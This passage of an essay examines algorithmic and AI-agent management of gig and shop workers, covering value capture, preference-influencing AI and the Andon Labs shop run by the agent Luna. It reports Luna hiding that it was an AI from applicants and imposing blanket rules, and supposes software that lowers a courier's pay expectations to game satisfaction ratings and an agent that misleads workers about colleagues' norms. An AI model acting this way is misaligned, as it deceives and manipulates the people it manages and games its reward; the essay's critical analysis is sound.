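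Some reactions seem to require the software because workers are responding to the measure itself. They may try to work out a secret formula, choose a route because it will look right on a customer's map, or describe themselves by a rating to two decimal places. In the slogan experiment, workers managed by an algorithm gave less advice than those managed by a person. Insecurity can't explain this difference, because managers were assigned at random.

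Fear of a rating, and the obedience that comes from it, mostly seem to require both the algorithm and insecure work. Suppose refusing a dangerous order adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the account. For a teacher who makes $200 a month from deliveries, that is an average loss of $2 a month. For someone who makes $1,800 and has no other income, it is $18, and if she loses the account she can't pay her rent. If the platform never closed accounts over refusals, neither worker would have this reason to accept the order. Charles had much more to lose than Tamara, which may be why he finished his delivery after the crash.

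Control still affects gig workers who have other income, however. *Precarious employment and its relation to mental well-being in the gig economy*, a 2026 study, found that insecure conditions were less strongly linked to poor wellbeing among people who did gig work on the side than among those who did it as their main job. For the side workers, having little autonomy or little chance to use their skills mattered more.

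## Do scores replace workers' own values?

A driver may follow a rating system for years only because they need the income. But some philosophers suspect that people who live with a score may come to want a high one more than the things it was meant to measure. The argument is plausible, and sociologists have found something like this among people applying to law school. Nobody seems to have shown that it happens to gig workers, though, because studies haven't checked what these workers do once a score stops bringing in work. If a platform's software can change what workers want, their later satisfaction is weak evidence that the platform has been good for them.

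### From step counts to values

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a European vacation with one of his relatives. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

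Nguyen calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings, often an institution, present her with a simplified version of those values, usually a number. That version then comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it. For example, a cleaner might start out wanting to leave each home the way its owner likes it. Her platform then shows her a rating of 4.8. The rating has captured her values if she now chooses what to clean in order to raise it, and no longer asks whether it is a good guide to her work.

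Many uses of numbers don't count as value capture. The cleaner can use her rating as a rough guide, as long as she sometimes checks it against what she cares about and would ignore it if it misled her. People can also take a number into account because others do. Nguyen imagines a future immigration activist who wants to attend a well-ranked law school for the influence it would bring, but who wouldn't simply pick the highest-ranked one if another taught activism better.

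Sometimes people describe their values differently after value capture, like someone who chose a career for joy and now cares only about the money. In what Nguyen calls "application capture", people describe their values as before but use a number to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may still say that she cares about truth, yet judge her articles by their citation counts. This is a problem for research based on interviews, because a freelancer could sincerely say that she cares about good design while judging every design by its star rating.

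### Why people adopt the number

Psychologists have found that people tend to believe information that is easy to process, and Nguyen suggests that this makes clear numbers more convincing than they should be when people reason privately. Numbers can also be a relief. In a game, players know what they are trying to do and how well they have done it, which people rarely know in the rest of life. To judge whether she had a good day, a courier would have to weigh her earnings, her safety, her tiredness and how she treated people, but if she goes by her score, she has an answer at once.

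Numbers are also easier to defend to others. A translator can tell a client or her mother that she has a 98% score, and they will understand, but she can explain why one of her translations is good only to someone who knows both languages. Nguyen draws here on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that large organizations prefer numbers because people with little shared background can use them. Nguyen has also seen groups agree that they care most about something vague, such as encouraging curiosity, and then make daily decisions by whatever figures were available.

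### Why better metrics may not help

Nguyen doubts that better scores would be enough, because the qualities that make a metric useful to a large institution make it a poor personal value. He takes an example from Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so officials far away can use it, but they can't tell from the acreage whether a family could live on the land.

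A person's values work better if she can adjust them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He realized from his dread that the goal didn't suit him, so he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with control, and he came home happy. Someone who adopts a metric unchanged loses the benefit of this feedback, even if she agreed to the metric and it measures something worthwhile. Nguyen accepts that the loss can be worth it, for instance when a whole country needs one clear target for vaccination.

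Nguyen puts more weight on choice in his 2026 book *The Score*, judging by *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), the Tanner Humanities Center's account of a public discussion of the book. People choose to play games and can stop to ask whether they were worth playing. Value capture, on this account, involves losing the ability to opt out and ask that question. Gig workers can't opt out of their ratings without giving up the work. But a driver can get ratings every day and still think they're nonsense, so compulsory scoring doesn't prove that anyone's values have changed.

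### What rankings did to law schools

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how American law schools changed after *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them. Their 2007 paper, *Rankings and Reactivity*, attributes the changes to two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief becomes true because people act on it. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but a tiny difference in their data ranks one five places higher. More of the best applicants choose that school, so its next class has better grades and test scores, which count toward its rank. The magazine that publishes the ranking also surveys academics and lawyers about schools' reputations, and those who know little about a school may rely on its previous rank. After a few years, the higher-ranked school may have stronger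 students. A freelancer's score could work the same way if a small drop in the search results leaves her with fewer and more difficult clients, who then give her worse reviews.

Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. One law school might train lawyers for poor neighborhoods, and another for large companies. Applicants could once see them as different kinds of school, but a ranking presents one as better than the other. The ranking formula gives no credit for serving the local community, so a school that spends money on this may fall behind. Upwork similarly scores translators and web designers on the same percentage scale.

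Citing Espeland and Sauder's 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, Nguyen reports that schools with distinctive missions dropped in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants. Most eventually gave up those missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the ranking.

Even so, Nguyen finds a clearer case of value capture in law school applicants than in the schools, whose administrators may have kept their own values and given in to pressure. Choosing a school used to make applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most seemed to assume that they should get into the "best" school, and that the ranking showed which one it was.

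This evidence doesn't transfer easily to gig workers. The applicants were choosing from the list, so they resemble platform clients who hire whoever has the highest score. Workers are more like the schools, and Nguyen thinks pressure could explain the schools' behavior. The applicants' motives are also less certain than they look. They may have cared about rank because employers do, and the evidence came from online discussions, which may have attracted the applicants most interested in rankings.

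A closer parallel is the UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee that produced it warned that it was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments still became very keen to move up, although no concrete reward depended on it. Like rated workers, these governments were being scored themselves. Their income did not depend on their rank, as a worker's can, but they may have wanted the prestige.

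García-Ruiz and Rocchi (2025) make a similar argument specifically about platforms in *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?* They argue that ratings lead workers to care more about their standing than about doing excellent work. They draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between goods internal to an activity, such as excellence in nursing, and external goods, such as money and status. Their article is about what would make work meaningful, and it doesn't measure whether anyone's values have changed. The studies they cite include the one on anticipatory compliance, but people can comply in that way and still care as much as ever about good work.

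### When a cruder value works better

Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, objects that people are sometimes better off with a simplified value, even an inaccurate one. One example is someone at high risk of alcoholism who would ideally have an occasional glass of wine. Any one drink is very unlikely to ruin her life, so each time she can reasonably decide to have it, but over the years these decisions add up to a serious danger. She may do better if she believes that a drink is never worth the risk, and an app that counts her sober time to the minute can help her keep that belief. Ridge argues that Nguyen moves too quickly from claiming that a value is oversimplified to claiming that it makes life worse.

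Some work has the same structure. Suppose that each time a driver glances at his phone, he has a one-in-100,000 chance of crashing. If he does it 20 times a day for 250 days, his chance of a crash is about 5%, though no single glance seems to matter. If his app scores his driving and he comes to hate losing points, he may drive more safely than someone who decides about each glance separately. But the same dislike of losing points could keep an exhausted driver on the road if the app scored him on how many requests he accepted. Ridge thinks game-like rewards are more promising outside work, where people choose them for themselves, and shares the concern that employers can use them to exploit workers.

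Nguyen doesn't answer Ridge directly in his 2024 paper, but he grants that people often want a device like a Fitbit to capture them, to help them overcome weakness of will. He could also reply that the driver isn't captured if he sometimes checks whether the score still makes him safer. This reply works less well for the drinker, who might start drinking again if she examined her rule and found that it exaggerated the danger. The two philosophers therefore still disagree about people who benefit from a value only as long as they don't question it.

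Gig workers may also chase their scores only because they need the money. Nguyen would agree that this isn't value capture, just as he accepts that law school administrators may have been responding to pressure. His theory would then have less of workers' behavior to explain, but that wouldn't show it to be false. Financial need also makes the theory hard to test, because workers who value their scores will behave like those who merely comply with them, as long as the scores bring in work.

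### What workers do when the score stops counting

Complying, identifying and valuing should lead to different behavior once a score no longer affects a worker's income:

| Situation | She only complied | She identified with the score | She valued the score for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app still shows the score, but it affects nothing | She stops working for it | A drop still makes her doubt her ability | She still gives up time or money to raise it |
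| A private job that the app doesn't record | She does what the client pays for | She wants to prove that she deserves her score | She would rather do a job that counts |
| She has left the platform | She forgets about it | She still describes herself by it | She misses having a score to raise |

Studies contain a few clues about what workers do when nobody is measuring them. The Amazon workers who tricked the tracking system to get a break, or to take more time over heavy items, seem to have been complying with demands for a high rate without valuing it for its own sake. If they had valued it, they would probably have tried to keep their rate as high as possible.

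Freelancers who took clients off the platform gave up the chance to improve their ratings, which suggests they wanted the income more than a better rating. The best candidate for value capture is the Upwork freelancer who was obsessed with his score and judged himself by it. His case resembles application capture, but his score also affected how much work he got, so he might have stopped checking it as soon as it no longer did.

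There is even less evidence about people who have left. Some of the couriers whom Foodora dropped in Turin still thought of themselves as riders, so an identity can outlast the job. But they identified with the work and with one another rather than with a score. When Tish lost her account at Handy, she wanted the record of her jobs for a practical reason, to show to future clients. Few studies follow gig workers over time, and none seems to have examined whether those who left still judged themselves by their old score or applied its standards in another job.

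Platforms sometimes accidentally create good conditions for testing whether scores have replaced workers' own values, as Glovo did when it stopped making couriers compete for slots. Researchers could have compared couriers' hours before and after the change. If couriers who used to work every Saturday evening kept doing so even when it paid no better than other times, they must have had some reason besides access to slots. But that reason might have been habit, or a suspicion that the company was still secretly scoring them, rather than a change in their values.

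To detect application capture, researchers could ask new freelance designers to rank their own past projects by quality, and ask independent designers to rank the same projects. They could repeat this after the freelancers had spent a year on a platform, and again after some had left it. If the freelancers' rankings moved away from the independent designers' and closer to their clients' star ratings, and stayed there even after they left, the score would probably have changed their standards. A comparison group of designers who had never used a platform would help rule out that any experience with clients has this effect.

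### A manager that lowers expectations

If researchers found that drivers had come to value their ratings for their own sake, the company couldn't show that the drivers had lost nothing just by pointing out that they were happy. Research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, helps explain why.

Most alignment methods treat people's preferences as fixed, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences change and that an AI system can change them. If developers train a system to get high ratings over time, it may learn to give people what they want, or to make them easier to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might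 learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She would then be truly satisfied with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

The same thing could happen to a courier if software set her pay and its developers rewarded it for the satisfaction she reported each month. She might give a 7 out of 10 when her hourly pay is what she expected, and a point more or less for every pound above or below that. At first she expects £12. The software could pay her £12, or it could pay her £8 for a month while telling her how little other couriers earn, until she expects only £9, and then pay her £10.

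| | Meeting her expectations | Lowering her expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in month 1 | £12 | £8 |
| Hourly pay in months 2–6 | £12 | £10 |
| Satisfaction in month 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Satisfaction in each of months 2–6 | 7 | 8 |
| Total of her six monthly answers | 42 | 43 |
| Total if she had always expected £12 | 42 | 28 |
| Total if she had always expected £9 | 60 | 46 |

The software gets a slightly higher total rating by lowering her expectations, although she earns about a fifth less. Nobody has to intend this, because the software only has to find what produces the higher total. The result is even more misleading if the developers ask her to judge the whole six months at the end. She now expects £9, so she would rate the first month 6 and the other five 8 each, a total of 46. If the software had paid her £12 throughout, she would still expect £12 and give a total of 42.

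The example assumes that expectations fall quickly and that satisfaction depends heavily on them. The Minecraft experiment gives some support to the second assumption, because people with human managers considered a rating less fair when it was lower than they had expected. We don't know how quickly a real courier would lower her expectations.

What the software does also depends on how far ahead it plans. The two courses tie at 35 points after five months, and lowering her expectations scores higher only after that, so software that planned one month ahead would pay her £12. Carroll and colleagues show that shorter planning can remove some incentives to influence people, but not all. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, because clickbait attracts people immediately and loses their trust later.

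The courier's case is relatively easy, because higher pay is better whether she expects £12 or £9. The software errs only because her standard changes. Cases where a person's old and new values conflict are harder. Another courier might at first keep Sundays free for her children but, after a year of bonuses and status tiers, sincerely prefer to work them. She would once have rejected her new schedule, but now the old one would bore her.

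### Whose judgment should count?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

A system that served the preferences people start with would protect the courier's Sundays, but it would also treat welcome changes as mistakes. The driver who got back on her feet through the work after years of illness might have wanted only quick money at first. A system could instead serve the preferences people would have developed without it. This would allow for ordinary changes of mind, but it would give up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have on their own. It would also require knowing what a courier would want if she had never used the app.

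One of the researchers' proposals allows influence only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If the underpaid courier would otherwise earn £9 an hour, the software could lower her expectations and still pass this test. But the proposal also rules out any option if another one that passes is better by some of those sets of preferences and equally good by the rest, so the software would have to pay her £12. The proposal helps the courier who used to keep her Sundays free less. If she would originally have preferred no platform at all to losing her Sundays, the software may not encourage her to work them, however much she would later enjoy it.

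*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. If a driver compares her rating with passengers' detailed comments and decides it is a fair guide, she has a better claim to have changed her own mind than a driver who becomes attached to her rating through weeks of bonus countdowns.

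Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A bonus can change a courier's goal for the week without affecting her identity or values, so a change in her goal isn't evidence that either of those has changed. They want designers to make sure that any changes in people's values are ones those people would endorse on reflection and aren't the result of manipulation. They also note that asking people what they prefer can shape their answers, so even a satisfaction survey isn't neutral.

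*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's objectives gradually become its users' preferences. For example, a platform's need for drivers on Saturday nights might become a driver's sincere wish to keep her top tier. She could then truthfully say that the app helped her get what she wanted.

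Studies of people using AI suggest that approval can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users rated real chatbot conversations positively more often than usual when the conversations had the potential to disempower them, and also when they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower than usual when a chatbot had distorted people's value judgments or actions. These low ratings don't establish that people generally notice such distortion, because the researchers often identified it by signs of regret and may have missed people who were happy with how their values had changed.

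*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, found that the AI changed what participants did but detected no change in how they rated it. The lack of complaints was therefore not evidence that their behavior was unaffected. Neither study involved workers. A user who dislikes a chatbot can usually say so without risk, whereas a courier may worry that the company will see what she says.

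A company that wants to show its software serves couriers therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend only on their current expectations. It could publish couriers' hourly earnings after costs and their injury rates. It could also ask new couriers what they want from the job before they start, and later show them those answers and how the app had tried to influence them. If they still approved of the app after seeing both, their approval would be better evidence that it serves them.

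## What changes when the manager is an AI agent?

A platform's scoring system gives workers a score they can't discuss with it. An AI agent manager can talk to workers, write new rules and give reasons for its decisions, so some findings about gig work may not apply to it. Workers can argue with the agent instead of guessing at a formula, but the agent can argue back and might change what they expect of themselves and one another. The evidence so far comes mainly from one shop in San Francisco and a few studies.

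### A goal instead of a formula

An AI agent manager is a language-model system that pursues a goal over time and directs people toward it. Glovo's score in Florence had four parts with set weights, which stayed the same until someone at the company changed them. An agent starts with something much vaguer, such as an instruction to make a profit, and has to work out what its staff should do.

Suppose customers of a delivery company start complaining about cold food. A scoring system only lowers the couriers' ratings. An AI agent could respond in ways that nobody planned. It could ask the couriers what happened, learn that one restaurant is slow, and send them there later. It could also conclude that the couriers are dawdling and forbid them to stop on the way.

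This flexibility makes an agent harder to predict. A platform could publish its formula, but an agent may not have one. Even if its owner reveals the instructions it received, a worker can't use them to predict how the agent will respond to her next sick day.

A worker can ask an AI agent to explain its decision. The freelancers on TalentFinder never learned which project had lowered their scores, whereas an agent can answer at any hour and reconsider if the worker points out a mistake. Its answer may not be the real explanation, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its decision, but the worker can still dispute the reason it gives.

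### An agent opens a shop

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna's instructions were to start a shop there and run it profitably, and it had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and access to the internet. Andon Labs announced this on April 9, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

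Luna, an AI agent, runs Andon Market through security cameras, email and a phone line, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It can't greet customers or restock shelves. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants doing that work. To fill these jobs, Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It offered some people a job after one call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

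Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Its stated reason was that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants". That is a poor defense, because applicants would want to know anything that would make them withdraw. People who take the job without knowing that their boss is an AI haven't agreed to that arrangement.

Once the shop was open, Luna also made rules. According to the magazine SUCCESS, it reviewed security footage, saw an employee checking a phone during a slow hour and updated the employee handbook. A human manager might have let it go or spoken quietly to that employee, but Luna made a written rule for everybody after a single observation.

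SUCCESS also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than the pay of the man it hired. This doesn't show that Luna would generally pay women less, because it had so few employees and differences in experience or duties might explain the gap. But employees who suspected bias could ask what the man had been hired to do, while couriers who suspect an app of cheating them usually can't compare even their duties with a coworker's.

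Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules. Luna made most of them without human input and consulted "the Board" when it got stuck. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something while Luna, the AI manager, was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept cash or a card because nobody had authorized staff to take payments. Vertesi and Enriquez found that platforms automate part of a manager's job and leave workers to cope with the rest. This employee was in much the same position, even though Luna can hold a conversation when it is online.

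Andon Labs limited how much harm Luna could do to the shop's staff. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. When the shop opened, Andon Labs wrote that "for now," "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Under the strict attendance policy that Luna wrote, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which quotes Andon Labs' account of August 14.

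The employee was on time only six times, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. If those shifts fell within 30 days and Luna had accepted no excuses, a simple program applying the policy would have issued a formal warning by then. Luna instead gave informal warnings and arranged extra training for months. Andon Labs explains that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

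*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes another dispute, in which the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

Eventually people at Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, then recommended that the company and the employee part ways. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

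Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, and acknowledged that it had needed to remind Luna to act. But the company had also suggested to Luna that the employee might not be the right fit, and a manager who hears that from the owners can guess what answer they expect. The people who reviewed Luna's recommendation worked for the same company, so their review wasn't an independent check. Some places legally require a human to review such decisions, as the next section discusses.

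Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". He is probably right, since the lateness had left the shop closed for hours at a time. But Luna wasn't being kind to the employee if it tolerated the lateness because of a missing file. Someone who arrives late for months and keeps the job can reasonably conclude that the written rule doesn't count, yet the rule applies again once the file is found. This employee had at least received warnings.

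Such patience could also affect the other staff. Punctual employees could see that a colleague who came late was still on the schedule. If being on time was a norm among them, this gave them less reason to follow it or to think badly of someone who was late.

Luna then replaced the employee too quickly. It recommended a candidate who seemed underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

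Remaining employees called reporting to the AI manager "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews, which drew on Perrigo's (2026) exclusive, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives a longer version of one man's remark. He said he found the arrangement sickening but was there because he needed a job, and that an industry rich enough to do anything should still ask whether it ought to.

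### What one shop can show

Andon Market shows that an agent can now handle most of a manager's dealings with an employee, from advertising the job to recommending dismissal. Before August, Andon Labs wasn't sure that current models would recommend dismissing an employee.

The company replayed the scenario with other models to see whether the result was specific to Luna. The most advanced models reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay included the same prompts, it shows what the models recommend when asked, but not whether any of them would have raised the matter without being asked.

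The replay also matters for workers because companies routinely switch to newer models. Andon Labs may have changed Luna's model during the experiment, since The Star names it as Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web as Claude Sonnet 4.6. If stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to recommend a dismissal, an upgrade could make the same lateness a firing offense without any change to the handbook.

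We can't tell from the shop how workers generally react to an AI manager. Its employees knew they were part of an experiment, journalists kept visiting, and a human company stood behind every decision. They may have complained more freely than workers whose employer would mind complaints, or put up with more because the experiment would presumably end. Andon Labs also benefits from the attention, and Barmann regards the shop as partly a stunt.

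Commercial pressure was also weak, because Andon Labs had never expected a profit. An owner who did would be less willing to let an agent forget its own rules for months. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months, which Petersson attributed to Luna's leniency and lack of business sense. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports in its headline that the shop had no customers and nothing useful for sale, and a shop like that loses money even if its staff are punctual.

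Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the staff have treated their manager as a joke. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see the strangest purchases. Unlike most couriers, the baristas worked in the same room, so they could laugh at Mona together.

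### Agents that hire strangers

On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, AI agents can post tasks for people to do in the physical world. An agent there might need someone only once, to collect a parcel or photograph a building, whereas Luna has a small staff it deals with every day.

Far more people have registered than there is work for. Signing up takes a few minutes and requires no commitment, so the number of registrations measures curiosity or the need for money much better than employment by AI.

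Even the tasks don't all come from agents. A February 2026 study of the marketplace found that software had directly submitted 99 of 303 tasks, about a third. Some of those may have come from a simple script, or from an agent that a person had told exactly what to post. The count would also miss any agent that used a web browser to fill in the ordinary form. So the study gives a rough idea of how much of the demand is automated, but not of how many people work for an AI.

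If this kind of work grows, it will probably resemble the loneliest gig work more than it resembles Andon Market. A person who does one errand for one agent has no colleagues to share norms with, no reason to expect a second errand, and no chance to learn the agent's habits. She may not even know what the errand is for. A courier can see that he is carrying someone's dinner, but a person who photographs a building for an agent may not know whether she is helping an architect or a burglar.

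### Working for a language model

A few studies have looked at how workers respond to AI managers that use language. In a 2026 interview study, workers ended up complying with AI that was meant to coordinate their work, and they had less contact with their colleagues. This could happen if, for example, an assistant suggests a plan for the day, which people change freely until a manager asks someone why she didn't follow it. After that, it is quicker to follow the plan. People might also talk to each other less because they can check with the assistant to see who is doing what.

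Couriers in Turin and London came to trust one another partly by sorting out punctures and shift swaps together. An AI agent that arranges every swap instantly saves them trouble, but it also removes one of their reasons to talk, which may make it harder for them to build that trust.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, a 2025 study, is about a different arrangement, in which an AI copy of a manager, trained on the manager's messages and past decisions, stands in for them. In workshops, managers and workers imagined such copies at work. They saw uses for the copies but worried about how they would affect relationships. Because the copies were imagined, these findings are only expectations. But a copy raises a problem that Luna doesn't, because an employee who gets a curt reply from it can't tell whether her manager thinks badly of her, and may hesitate to ask.

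Experiments with language-model managers found no difference in how people behaved, but did find that people felt lower in status. In the slogan-writing experiment, by contrast, people gave others less advice after an algorithm had managed them. The results may conflict because the managers and tasks differed, or because the language-model experiments missed a small difference in behavior.

The loss of status directly affects how workers see themselves. A supervisor's attention is partly a sign that someone's work deserves a person's time. When a company hands supervision to software, employees may conclude that they aren't worth a manager's salary, even if the software treats them politely and fairly. The Andon Market employees who found their boss nauseating weren't complaining about their shifts. Employers can easily overlook this loss because it doesn't show up in output.

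How an agent treats people also depends on what it will give up for them. Suppose an employee can unpack 100 boxes a day if she does nothing else, or 90 if she also serves customers, which she enjoys. An instruction to make a profit doesn't determine which the agent should choose, since a happier employee may stay longer. In November 2026, researchers tested how people and 21 AI models trade off output against a worker's enjoyment.

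Such a test is useful because a model's own leanings affect how it handles any question that its instructions leave open. Those leanings may not last in a real job, where the owner's demands and weeks of poor sales could push an agent the other way. An agent also has to find out what its staff enjoy, and people don't always tell their boss the truth about that.

Human managers vary a good deal in how harsh they are, so a worker with a harsh manager can look for a kinder one. If a thousand shops used the same model with similar instructions, their AI managers would probably all treat her the same way.

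### Could an agent talk workers into new norms?

Unlike a score, which can only reward or punish, an AI agent can also tell an employee that good colleagues answer messages on their day off, and tailor its reasons to her. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes workers' norms, but an experiment on political opinions offers a rough guide.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 21 points.

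If the same holds at work, an AI manager that openly argues its case to an employee is more of a worry than one that drops hints into messages about the rota. Employees are used to bosses explaining why the team should be more flexible about weekends, so an agent would have no need to hide what it was doing.

A workplace differs from the experiment in ways that could make persuasion stronger or weaker. The chatbot had no power over anyone's income. An employee may say she agrees with an AI manager because it decides her hours, and a researcher reading the transcript could mistake her compliance for a change of mind. People may also discount advice from software that stands to gain from it. Xu and colleagues' participants gave less weight to an algorithm's recommendation than to a manager's, but that algorithm didn't answer objections.

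A bigger difference is that an agent that talks to each employee separately can directly influence what they believe their colleagues do, and norms depend partly on that belief. Suppose five people work in a shop, and each would stay 15 minutes unpaid to tidy up if she thought at least three of the other four did. Nobody stays at present, but the agent mentions to each of them that three colleagues usually do. If they all believe it, all five stay, and from then on what they see confirms the claim.

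An AI manager could start a norm of unpaid evening work in a shop without lying to employees or changing their minds about whether such work is fair. In a message to everybody, it could thank the one employee who stays late because she likes a tidy shop, and never mention those who went home. If others start staying every evening too, they will soon notice someone who leaves on time.

The trick fails if the five talk to one another first. This makes the loss of contact in the interview study more worrying, because people who rarely talk have to rely on their manager for news of one another. A researcher could test for this effect by asking employees what their colleagues do, and then asking the colleagues. If the answers differ more after an agent takes over, and the errors all favor the employer, the agent is probably causing them, whether or not anyone designed it to.

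An agent might also lower what people expect for themselves, as the software in the previous section's example did. Designers would have to write a scoring system's discouraging messages, whereas a language model could generate them in conversation.

### Which findings about gig work carry over?

The effect of needing the money should carry over to AI agents most reliably, because it doesn't depend on how the manager works. The man who found Andon Market sickening stayed because he needed a job, much as couriers who live on their earnings accept nearly every order. If an agent recommends a worker's dismissal, being pleasant to talk to doesn't help her pay the rent.

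An AI agent should make management less opaque in one respect, because employees can ask it about a particular decision. Opacity could still get worse in another respect, because the standard behind the decisions can change with a new model or a lost file, and so may be less stable than any formula. Employees may then develop superstitions about the agent instead of the score. Someone who gets the shift she wanted after sending a long, apologetic message might keep writing such messages for years. This would still be anticipatory compliance, and perhaps a more humiliating kind, because she would be adjusting her manner as well as her working methods.

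How isolated workers are depends more on the workplace than on the manager. The baristas in Stockholm work at the same counter and have made fun of Mona together, while people who run errands for agents on RentAHuman may never meet. Even when people work in the same room, an agent that handles all the coordination could gradually reduce their contact with each other.

The muted reaction to bad news could reverse when the manager is an AI agent. The Minecraft players seemed less offended by a low rating from a rule-based AI. But Luna has a name, reverses its decisions and writes "STOP" in capitals. People may well take offense at that, and its employees' words don't suggest calm acceptance. However, language models vary, and a courteous one that always gives a reason might soothe people better than either a rule-based program or a person.

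Employees could resent an AI manager more than couriers resent their app and still strike or protest less. A station supervisor in China can settle a courier's complaint before it spreads, and an AI agent could do the same for every employee at once. It might offer one employee a better shift and another an apology, and each might then drop a complaint they all shared.

Workers will probably still game the system when an agent runs it. Couriers fake their location because the software responds to locations, but an agent responds to what people tell it, so the obvious way to game it is to persuade it. In an earlier experiment in Anthropic's lunchroom, staff persuaded an agent called Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. Agents are getting harder to fool. Lichtenberg describes one that refused a request from Fortune's journalists even though they supported it with a forged letter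 on hotel paper.

This might change what workers think is fair. The warehouse worker who scanned ten books in a row was proud of his method, and he hadn't lied to anyone. But inventing a sick grandmother to get a day off is lying, even if the only recipient is software. Some people will feel that they don't owe a machine honesty, and they may find it hard to lie only to machines. Good tricks would also be harder to share, because an agent that gets the same excuse from several workers in a week may start to question it.

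The finding that workers have only narrow choices is the most likely to reverse, because an AI agent can negotiate. Cameron's drivers could decline a fare but not negotiate it. An employee could ask Luna for later shifts in return for working Sundays, an offer that ride-hailing apps have no way to handle. She would have more control than the drivers, but only if the agent had a reason to agree. If it could easily replace her, it might only refuse more politely than an app would.

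An AI agent could also take choices away from workers. The drivers decided whether to chat with passengers and whose directions to follow partly because the app did not regulate either. Luna took a position on phones as soon as it saw one. An agent that watches the cameras all day and keeps writing rules might leave employees fewer decisions than either an app or a human manager with other things to do.

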